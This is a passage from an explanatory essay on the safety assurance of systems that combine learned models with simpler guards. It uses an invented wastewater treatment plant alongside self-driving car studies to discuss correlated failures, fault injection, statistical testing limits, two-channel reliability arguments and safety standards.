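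The practice distinguishes two boundaries. The outer one contains the acceptable states, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole protection system. A recovery function takes over at the inner one, called the trigger threshold. At the invented plant, the outer boundary is 5 mg per litre and the inner one is 1.5 mg per litre.

Designers must quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred. The monitor, switch and recovery functions must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, and designers must ensure that the system detects and handles their failures. The recovery function may use only validated data, and its output must be available when it is selected. The monitor must also be able to move from one recovery function to another, as the plant would need on the night of the solvent incident.

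Designers must also calculate the system's coverage. If D_M is the set of operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set where at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF,

the points that belong to both. They must ensure that the protection system operates only within this coverage. This is a strict rule for known conditions, but designers calculate both sets before operation. At the treatment works, the night of the solvent lies outside the true coverage of a fallback that only adds air, and none of the readings of incoming sewage would reveal it.

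ASTM is less strict about needless fallbacks and rapid switching. It recommends but does not require an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures to prevent frequent switching back and forth. It also recommends that designers not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Simplex responds to what is happening in the plant, but a simulator can also reject a dangerous plan before anyone carries it out. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) presents CCSS-IX, a learned simulator of a treatment plant with checks around it. When an operator proposes a schedule for aeration or chemical dosing, the simulator predicts whether a quantity such as nitrous oxide will exceed a limit.

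The checks lead to one of four outcomes. CCSS-IX accepts a plan if it resembles past operation and the predictions are consistent. It abstains if the plan is too unfamiliar, but can "reopen" an unfamiliar plan if its scores are still normal compared with past data. The fourth outcome is a "witness", a counterexample to the simulator's approval. To look for one, the software splits the plan at its largest changes, such as a step in aeration, and simulates the pieces in sequence. In one case, the ordinary prediction peaked at 0.0426, below the limit of 0.0465, but splitting the plan at an aeration change gave 0.0549. The mechanistic benchmark model used as the truth gave 0.0599.

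In tests against that benchmark, the simulator wrongly approved 187 plans with low oxygen over a horizon of 16 steps. The witness check caught 93 of them but also blocked 16 of 653 safe plans. Over 24 steps, it caught none of 194 such low-oxygen plans. On records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen, the share of unsafe acceptances was 26.6% with a familiarity check alone and 4.7% with the full checks. All the tests on real plants replayed past records, so CCSS-IX has not yet controlled a real plant.

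Simethy and colleagues base their thresholds on conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022. In its standard form, the method takes n past cases with known outcomes and counts the unsafe approvals, k, at each setting of a threshold. It then selects the most permissive setting for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable rate of unsafe approvals. A stricter setting must never add an unsafe approval. With 64 past cases, the number used for Avedøre, and α at 10%, the setting may allow at most five. The chance of an unsafe approval in the next case is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible sets of past cases. No assumption about the simulator's accuracy is necessary.

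The guarantee requires the 64 past cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 65 is equally likely. Successive days at a treatment plant satisfy this only roughly, and a new factory or a drifting sensor violates it. CCSS-IX also departs from the standard form by setting its limits on familiarity and consistency at the 90th percentile of past scores. This controls how often ordinary plans look unusual, but not how often approved plans are unsafe. Simethy and colleagues claim a finite-sample guarantee but state no theorem for the full set of checks, and they warn that 64 cases leave the limits uncertain.

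Even where exchangeability holds, the 10% is an average over all plans. As with average accuracy, a screen could have this average and still wrongly approve every plan involving novel sewage.

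## Testing the combined system on conditions nobody planned for

Engineers can test a plant on conditions absent from its models' training data, though not on sewage that nobody has imagined. A sensible order is to record every member's failures on the same inputs, hold out whole conditions from training, inject faults into the parts that the members share, and then search for inputs that make all the members fail at once.

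### Recording failures jointly

Separate accuracy scores cannot show how often two members fail together, because they leave out the covariance. The test log therefore needs one row per input, with each member's answer, the combined decision and the right answer. Chen and May (2014) point out in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* that theories based on difficulty functions describe averages over many possible programs, whereas a builder has to judge one specific pair.

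Suppose the engineers at the hypothetical plant run both models on 10,000 intervals of ordinary sewage and 400 from difficult conditions, such as cold spells, public holidays and known factory discharges. They work out the right stage afterwards from measurements in the tank.

| Result | Easy conditions | Hard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1 | 36 |
| Only the learned model wrong | 9 | 164 |
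| Only the mass balance wrong | 499 | 4 |
| Both right | 9,491 | 196 |

In the hard conditions, the learned model fails on 50% of the 400 inputs and the mass balance on 10%, as in the earlier calculations. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 20 inputs, but both fail on 36. That is 36 of the mass balance's 40 failures, so the two methods' failures probably share a cause, which engineers can look for in those 36 rows of the log.

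Joint failures occurred in 37 of 10,400 tests, or 0.36%. This overestimates the rate in operation because hard inputs make up 4% of the tests but only 1% of the plant's inputs. Weighted to match the plant's inputs, the rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09, or 0.10%. This is nearly twice the 0.055% calculated earlier assuming failures were independent within each condition.

Combining the two columns would also hide the pattern. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that a high overall score can mask poor results in a rare group, and that pooling groups can reverse a relationship. They cite a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men overall, although each graduate department favoured women. Similarly, two members could fail together more often than independence predicts in the pooled data,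 but less often within each condition. No algorithm can find the right groups from the data alone, so someone who knows the plant has to choose them.

### Holding out whole conditions

Engineers usually test a learned model by setting aside a random sample of the records, say 20%, and training on the rest. At the plant, a four-hour discharge covers 16 intervals. The chance that all 16 land in the test sample is 0.2 to the power of 16, or about one in 150 billion. The model therefore practically always trains on part of any such event in its test, and neighbouring intervals are nearly identical.

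Kroll and Berzins describe even careful tests on held-out data as optimistic. Their example is software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. The predictions succeeded at first but became less useful as staff and habits changed, and a score that worked in one hospital often worked less well in another.

In a harder test, the engineers remove an entire season, site or type of fault from the training data, rebuild the system and test it on what they removed. They repeat this for each condition and add the results to the joint table. Each time, they have to re-estimate everything that depends on the records, including the novelty detector's threshold, the gate's weights and the factor 0.5 in the mass balance. If they keep a factor that was tuned on winter data, winter is not an unseen condition for the mass balance.

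The number of conditions matters more than the number of intervals. A winter of 90 days provides 8,640 intervals, but it is only one winter, and the next may differ in ways that don't appear in that data. Once engineers change the system in response to a held-out condition, that condition is no longer new, so they should reserve some conditions for the final test.

Records can omit the worst conditions. Kroll and Berzins retell how statisticians studied damage to British bombers in the Second World War. Few of the returning aircraft had been hit in the engines, because aircraft hit there did not return. A treatment plant's records may similarly lack the nights when grease blocked the sensors or the operators took manual control. The engineers should try to recover data from those nights using maintenance logs before deciding which conditions to hold out.

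### Breaking the parts that members share

Engineers can test for faults in equipment or software that all the members use by introducing such faults on purpose and comparing the results with an otherwise identical run. Holding out data does not test for these faults. At the plant, the shared parts include the sensors, their clocks, the software that cleans the readings and the labels that record the right stage.

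A clock fault is easy to overlook. If the flow meter's clock is an hour slow on the night of the factory's discharge, the mass balance uses the old flow for the first hour and selects the low stage, as it would with a stuck flow meter. Both models are then wrong for four intervals, although every sensor measures correctly.

The cleaning software can do more damage. If it treats any jump of more than 50% as a sensor error and repeats the previous value, it discards the doubled flow and the raised organic matter but keeps the halved ammonium. The mass balance then gives 49 kg an hour, less than on a normal night.

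Wrong labels affect the test as well as the model. If the staff fill gaps in the records with the stage that the mass balance would have chosen, the learned model will pick up the mass balance's mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct. The engineers can corrupt a known share of the labels, retrain, and check whether the joint table shows the corruption.

Driving researchers have done much more of this testing than wastewater engineers. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected camera and lidar faults into a simulation of Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system that combines the two sensors. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if it occurred with the fault but not without it. Violations included collisions, running red lights,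 blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination.

A tilted camera led to violations in fewer than 1% of scenarios, but a tilted lidar did so in 95%. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar for distances, so lidar data can correct a misaligned camera but not the reverse. Using both sensors therefore protects the car mainly against camera misalignment, which the builders could not have learned from the accuracy of the fused output.

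A scenario counted toward the 95 if a search program, looking for the most harmful settings of each fault, found more than five that caused a violation, so the 95 is not a crash rate. Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of people and vehicles. They reproduced 82% of the selected cases with a tilted lidar and 92% of those with a strong light shining at both the camera and the lidar. The light is the most worrying of these faults because it disables both sensors at once.

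In *MSC-Bench* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues also found that joint faults do the most harm. They corrupted recorded data in 16 ways and tested six programs that detect objects by combining camera and lidar data. Losing some camera images or some lidar echoes did little harm, but losing both did a great deal. The program with the best score on clean data (74.0) kept 62% of that score on average under corruption, while another with a clean score of 72.9 kept 67%. Anyone choosing between them by clean score alone would have picked the less robust program.

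Engineers should also test each fault at several strengths. In the same experiments, performance held steady when the chance of a frozen frame was 20% or 40%, then fell sharply at 60%. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) rotated the lidar by up to 2 degrees and delayed signals by up to half a second. Even a 2-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 1.7 metres, and a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in half a second. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists physical causes for such errors, including vibration that shifts the sensors relative to each other, heat that alters a radar's calibration, and delays in timestamping.

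Chen and May inject faults into the code of each program separately, record which inputs make it fail, and use the overlap to estimate how often both programs would fail together. This works for a specific pair without waiting for rare failures, but it depends on the injected faults resembling real ones.

### Searching for errors in the combination itself

A combined system can fail even when one of its members is right. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents FusED, a program for finding such failures. The researchers applied it to Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system in which camera and radar each estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a fusion rule combines the two estimates into one.

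In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar gave a distance of 3.9 metres, while the camera gave 11.8 metres with low confidence. Openpilot's rule ignored any vehicle if the camera's confidence in it was below 50%, unless the car was already moving slowly and close to it. The fused output therefore showed an empty road, and the car hit the cyclist.

Zhong and colleagues say that a fusion fault occurs when

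(smallest error of any sensor) + tolerance < error of the fused output.

FusED starts with random traffic scenes that vary the weather, the lighting, and the types, speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles. It simulates each scene and scores it on whether the car crashed, how close the car came to the vehicle ahead, and how often fusion faults occurred in the last 2.5 seconds. It then mixes and alters the best-scoring scenes to produce the next generation. A full search runs ten generations of 50 simulations each.

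A crash that follows a fusion fault may have had another cause, such as late braking. FusED therefore reruns each crash with a substitute rule that always picks the sensor closest to the truth. If the crash disappears, FusED attributes it to the original fusion rule. This comparison works only if nothing else changes between the runs, so Zhong and colleagues removed random delays between the simulator and Openpilot that could have changed the outcome. They repeated 200 scenes as a check, and every one ended the same way as before.

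FusED found more than 150 crashes caused by fusion, across Openpilot's fusion rule and a widely used alternative. Depending on the rule and the road, it found between 23% and 65% more than the better of two simpler searches. The researchers then wrote a new rule that makes more use of the radar and tracks vehicles about to cut in, and it avoided 137 of 182 distinct crashes. However, they tested it only on crashes they had already found, and only in the seconds before impact, so nobody knows how many new crashes it would cause.

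The same check would be useful at the plant. On the night of the factory's discharge, averaging the two models' probabilities selects the low stage, but rerunning the night with only the better model selects the high stage, so the averaging caused the error. On the night of the solvent, both models select the low stage, so switching to either one alone would not help. FusED would discard that night because it searches only for errors caused by combining the models.

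### Searching for inputs that defeat every member

A search for coincident failures has to reward scenes in which even the most accurate member is far from the truth. It does this by maximising the smallest of the members' errors, whereas FusED is designed to keep that error small. Researchers already use related searches to find failures of perception as a whole. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) used one in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* to find weaknesses in Apollo's perception, which they exploited to cause collisions in simulation.

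The simulator must model more of the plant than the members do. If it calculates the true oxygen demand with the same formula as the mass balance, the mass balance can never be wrong in simulation, so the search will find no coincident failures. A useful simulator would let the search vary the health of the bacteria, the share of organic matter they burn, and inflows that bypass the sensors.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that the software behind a self-driving car's two main sensors can miss the same physical object. Camera and lidar work on different principles, and designers had assumed that an attacker could not defeat both at once. The researchers shaped ordinary-looking road objects to do so, and over 90% of the attempts succeeded across several types of object and fusion methods. In simulation, a car with an industry-grade driving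 system hit the object every time.

The researchers also printed objects and recorded them with real sensors. The University of California, Irvine article *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes a test with a real vehicle in which neither the camera software nor the lidar software identified a rock-shaped object. The best defences the team tried lowered the attack's success rate only to 66%. By May 2021 the team had told 31 companies about the vulnerability, and 19 had replied that they were looking into it.

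Such an object is unlikely to appear by accident, so the 90% does not measure how often the two sensors fail together on ordinary roads. The study does disprove the claim that no input can defeat both. It also shows that multiplying their failure rates does not give the risk from a deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the input.

### How much a number of tests can support

Engineers cannot estimate a failure rate from failures found by searching, because the search selects inputs that cause harm. They need tests drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the rate of coincident failure is p, the chance that n independent tests contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no coincident failure occurs in n tests, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

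Supporting a claimed coincident failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without such a failure. At the plant, collecting that many intervals would take more than eight and a half years, and intervals from the same night are too similar to count as independent. If one coincident failure occurs in n tests, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 470,000 tests.

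The limit applies only to the conditions from which the tests came. Let q be the share of operation made up of conditions missing from the tests, p_t the rate of coincident failure in the tested conditions, and p_m the rate in the missing ones. The overall rate is

(1 − q) × p_t + q × p_m.

The tests put an upper limit on p_t but provide no information about p_m, which could be as high as 1. Suppose a better pair of models passes 300,000 tests on ordinary sewage, but novel inputs make up 1% of operation and both models fail on 5% of them. The novel inputs alone then cause coincident failures on 1 in 2,000 inputs, 50 times the claimed rate. More tests on ordinary sewage would lower the limit on p_t but would not change the rate of failures from novel inputs.

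### Estimating how many surprises are still to come

If the operators keep a log of surprises, they can estimate how often new kinds will appear. Suppose the staff have sorted 200 logged surprises into kinds, such as a sugary discharge or a blocked sensor, and 12 of those kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that 12/200, or 6%, of future surprises will be of a kind not yet in the log.

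Of the 200 surprises, 12 were the only one of their kind, so 6% would have been new when compared with a log of the other 199. The next surprise should have about the same chance of being new, as long as conditions stay the same. A new industrial estate or a change in the sewer network would break that assumption.

If surprises take up 1% of the plant's operating time and the unseen kinds last as long as the rest, the unseen kinds take up about 0.06% of it. That is 60 times the 1 in 100,000 claimed earlier. The claim would fail unless the combined system handled nearly all the unseen kinds correctly, and tests on the known kinds cannot establish that.

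The estimate is rough because twelve is a small count, and the true share could easily be 3% or 9%. It also depends on how finely the staff sort events. Separating sugar from starch and milk, for example, leaves more kinds of event with only one entry. The log also omits surprises that nobody noticed, probably including those on which both models agreed.

### Watching the members after release

Once the plant is running, the easiest thing to monitor is how often the models disagree. With the rates used so far, they disagree on 5.5% of inputs, or about 37 intervals a week. A lasting rise may mean that the sewage has changed or a sensor is failing. The staff should set the alarm limits from how much the count actually varies from week to week, because disagreements come in clusters, for example on mornings when the sewage is strong.

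A fall in disagreement deserves the same attention, although it looks like an improvement. If the works retrains the learned model every few months, using the stage chosen by the mass balance as the right answer, the learned model gradually becomes a copy of the mass balance and disagreement drops towards zero. Both models are then wrong on the same 5.05% of inputs, about 50 times the 0.10% estimated from the joint table, and nobody is warned because the models agree.

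Members can also become more alike without copying each other. If the engineers retune both models on the same new records, an error in those records affects both. An update to the shared cleaning software can introduce the same fault into every member at once. Improving each member separately does not guarantee that their errors will differ, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models tend to make more similar mistakes.

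To notice this, the staff have to check some of the intervals on which the models agree, because they will never find a coincident failure by investigating only disagreements. Checking 100 randomly chosen intervals a month would have a more than 99% chance of revealing the copied model in the first month. A small increase would take far longer to detect, because even 1,200 checks in a year without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below 0.25%. Kroll and Berzins note that many commercial systems depend on large numbers of people to label operational data in this way, and that the expense tempts companies to cut back.

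The works should update one member at a time, then rerun the stored tests and compare the new joint table with the old one. Kroll and Berzins describe how models that keep learning in operation can lose the ability to handle rare cases that last appeared many updates ago, and rerunning the tests also catches this. The works should therefore keep the records of the factory's discharge in the stored tests permanently, even if the factory closes.

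## What a safety case can claim for a combined system

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The builder of a combined system usually wants to claim a low failure rate, and the quickest way to get one is to multiply the members' separate rates. At the invented plant this gives 0.599% × 5.05%, or 0.03%, while the rate in the joint test log was 0.10%. A town might accept an error of that size. But where the target is one failure in a billion hours, nearly all of the claimed safety would come from the multiplication, so engineers need a good reason to trust it.

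### Three sensors instead of a billion hours

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, sets a target probability of one in a billion per hour for accidents in which the self-driving car is at fault. Americans drive less than 300 hours a year on average, so a typical driver would need about 3.3 million years to expect one such accident. Without further assumptions, demonstrating this rate takes more than a billion hours of driving, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider unrealistic.

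They propose three sensing subsystems, each engineered separately and using a different technology. Each one decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. Suppose no subsystem makes either error with a probability above p. The researchers then assume that for any two subsystems

P(both miss) ≤ c × p²,

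and the same for ghosts. Independence would give c = 1, and a larger c allows for some dependence. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6cp². If c is 1, the target requires p to be about 1 in 77,000. Engineers can check that by testing each subsystem separately on something like 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

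Simpler versions of the argument leave out c. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the probability that two independent sensing subsystems fail at the same time as p². According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of recordings are enough to validate a channel. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

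Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for a small c. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but rarely a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so the two don't make the same type of error. This is plausible for the causes they list, but the specially shaped road objects described earlier caused both camera and lidar to miss an obstacle, which is the same type of error.

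A rare shared cause is enough to make c very large. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, and one in a hundred of those misses has a cause that makes another subsystem miss too. Those two subsystems then miss together once in 10 million hours. If their misses were independent, they would miss together once in 10 billion hours, so c is 1,000 and the limit on misses is 300 times the target. If the engineers then halve each subsystem's error rate without reducing the misses from the shared cause, c quadruples.

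### How much a small correlation costs

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express the same problem as a correlation. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρ × p + p².

This is the covariance formula from the calculation of coincident failures, in different notation. If p is 1 in 100,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term a thousand times the second.

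Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how this changes the amount of test data needed. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a camera system is safer than human drivers takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent subsystems, the number falls to 52 million images, which is feasible. With a correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems, it is 37 billion.

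They also measured how strongly failures were correlated between small networks that classify handwritten letters or simple photographs. For two networks trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. On the inputs where the networks were most confident, nearly all their errors coincided, although mislabelled test images could explain some of that.

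Gottschalk and colleagues then trained networks to fail on different inputs. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, to represent different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to justify multiplying the networks' error rates. The researchers call these results preliminary. Their networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of inputs, far too many for a car's safety system, and real cameras and radars differ from each other more than two views of a digit do. Still, the results show that an engineer has to demonstrate a low correlation instead of assuming it.

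Showing that the correlation between subsystem failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. If the tolerable rate of joint failure is t, each subsystem can be allowed to fail with probability √t, provided the correlation is not much larger than √t either. A correlation estimated from N tests typically has an error of about 1/√N, so reducing that error to √t takes at least 1/t tests. Testing the whole system directly takes about the same number, because a joint failure is a failure of the whole system, and showing that such failures are rare requires a test long enough to reveal them.

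### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, had made this point about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

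Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the rate would keep falling at the same pace. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Butler and Finelli argue that running several versions and voting lets each version have a moderate failure rate that tests can confirm only if the versions fail independently. No experiment can establish that independence at the low failure rates required of the combined system, and they don't find the subjective arguments for it strong enough to accept it as an axiom. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

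Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate in 1.3 years. The treatment works is also slow, making one decision every 15 minutes. A simulator that took a tenth of a second per decision would get through 300,000 decisions in about eight hours, compared with more than eight years at the plant. But someone must also determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and a simulator includes only the kinds of sewage that its builders thought of. For a slow plant, it is therefore harder to make the tests resemble the sewage that will arrive than to find time to run them.

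### A channel that may have no faults

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is an ordinary complex system, expected to contain faults. Channel B is so simple, and has been analysed so thoroughly, that it may contain none. They begin with the case in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

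A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let q_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand that it could meet in operation. If B is perfect, it never fails, so both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × q_B.

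The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault does not depend on the next demand. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates may not be valid, because an input that is hard for A may also be hard for B. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does, although a faulty B would probably be right on most of those demands.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails with a probability of at most

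0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Supporting the figure for A takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 300,000 needed for the pair, and the rest of the evidence comes from analysing B.

The 1 in 100 is harder to justify. Tests can't measure it directly, because a perfect B and a B with a rare fault could both run for a long time without failing. In his slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby argues that people who don't believe a program is perfect may still concede that it could be, and that perfection becomes more likely the more thoroughly engineers have verified the program. An assessor can check how often similar programs that passed the same analysis later turned out to have faults, but the final number is still a judgement.

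The assessor doesn't know p_A or q_B exactly, and this is where dependence can return, as Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge. If the same people wrote the requirements for both channels, a mistake in the requirements would make both worse than expected. In that case, multiplying the two best estimates gives too low a result. Littlewood and Rushby show that three estimates are enough for a conservative limit. The third, c, is the probability that a shared misunderstanding has ruined both channels. Assuming that both would then fail on every demand, and that the assessor's doubts about them are otherwise unrelated, gives

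P(both fail) ≤ c + (1 − c) × p_A × q_B.

If c is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises about a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00101. Further analysis of B would then achieve almost nothing, so the engineers should spend their time questioning the requirements.

The channel may also not need to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it is practically perfect. Littlewood and Rushby also cover the opposite error, in which a channel acts when it shouldn't, and apply their results to monitors proposed for aircraft. In an aircraft, an unneeded intervention can be as dangerous as a missed one, as the nose-down commands on the A321 showed.

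### Perfect against which list

The plant's mass balance can't serve as channel B because it picks the wrong stage in 5% of ordinary intervals. The ammonium monitor is a better candidate. Its specification could be a single rule that runs the high stage if the tank reading exceeds 1.5 mg per litre. An engineer could check every path through a program this simple in an afternoon.

But on the night of the tanker, a monitor that follows this rule perfectly still fails to prevent the plant from breaching its permit, because the people who wrote the rule assumed ammonium would rise more slowly.

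Rushby partly anticipates this problem by defining perfection relative to the critical claims in the safety case, because specifications may be flawed. At the plant, the critical claim is that ammonium leaving the tank stays below 5 mg per litre. This definition is more realistic, but the monitor is certainly imperfect by it, since it fails in both the tanker and solvent cases. Then q_B is 1, so the limit on joint failures is no lower than A's failure rate.

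The engineers can restore a low q_B by limiting the claim to stated conditions, such as healthy bacteria, a load of at most 6 kg of ammonium nitrogen an hour and a working sensor. The calculation is then valid within those conditions, but unknown unknowns are by definition outside them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the same difficulty for self-driving cars, which operate in an "open context" that no one can specify completely because it contains conditions nobody knew about and changes over time. They therefore doubt that conventional safety engineering, which expects a correct and complete specification before operation begins, can work for such systems.

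### Guard the learned model or improve it

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argued in 2024 that a safety case should rely on learned models as little as possible. Engineers traditionally want an almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning. They would prevent the learned part from causing harm by surrounding it with simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. The Simplex design is an example. The Littlewood–Rushby calculation shows why the approach appeals to an assessor, who can base most of the argument on a component that people understand.

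The weakness of this position is that a simple guard may not detect the danger. A program that stops a car before it hits a pedestrian must first detect the pedestrian, and usually only a learned model can do that. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and suggest placing less trust in such models, for instance by using several different ones, but they accept that engineers will also have to assure the models themselves.

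In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard for safety in the event of malfunctions. The standard recommends 83 methods for developing and checking software. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. If engineers have a specification but can't interpret the model, they lose about three quarters of the verification methods but keep nearly all the testing methods.

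Salay and Czarnecki respond by adapting the requirements to machine learning. Engineers can't fully define a pedestrian, but they can write a partial definition and set requirements for the training data. This approach improves the component that makes most of the decisions, including those that no guard checks. But a training set covers a limited number of cases, while a specification can cover infinitely many, and Salay and Czarnecki don't accept training data as an adequate substitute.

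The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports parts of both positions. It states that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must allow for this, for example by having a car slow down when it can't identify an object ahead. But it also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to maintain a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are intended for. It also says that mixing several models or switching between them should work better than using a single robust model, which may be too conservative to perform well.

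That redesign is a long way off. According to the National Academies, methods that mathematically verify neural networks work on small images but fall orders of magnitude short of the scale of the models used for perception. The report also finds that a novelty detector is valid only if the training data vary in every way that matters for future surprises, which nobody can check before deployment. Even full verification would cover only the conditions the model's developers intended.

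The National Academies suggest in their report that several teams write the requirements independently, and they treat good agreement among the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement helps detect one team's slips, but it doesn't rule out an omission that all the teams share. The students who forgot the 180-degree case in 1986 agreed with each other, and several teams could easily omit the same condition, such as the food factory. The differences between the teams' lists are probably more useful, since each item that only one team thought of is a condition the others missed.

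Which approach deserves more effort depends on whether a simple measurement can reveal the danger. At the treatment works, an ammonium sensor in the tank can reveal it, so the safety case should rest mostly on a guard. A self-driving car has no equivalent sensor for pedestrians, so its makers have to do the harder job of assuring the learned part.

Physical knowledge can contribute to both. *AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the certification company DNV, recommends combining learned and causal models where failures are rare and severe, because records of severe failures are scarce. Its example is a golf shot on the moon. Tournament records could not show how far the ball would fly, but the equation of its flight can be solved for lunar gravity and no air. Such a calculation is good evidence for a safety case when the new condition changes a quantity already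 in the equation, which the solvent at the plant did not.

### What standards and regulators accept

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy through a procedure called decomposition. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide a D requirement between two components that each meet it at level B, provided the two are sufficiently independent. They may also develop one component to level D and the other under ordinary quality management, which suits a learned model with a simple guard. Two copies of the same software don't normally count as sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure, but the standard doesn't require them to multiply failure rates.

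A second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and provide evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous ones is low enough. This last requirement is the closest to what a combined system is meant to provide, but the standard gives no formula for translating the diversity of two models into a reduction in that risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument that covers the data, the training and monitoring in use.

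IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, is the general standard for industrial plants. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the strictest safety level, even though such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

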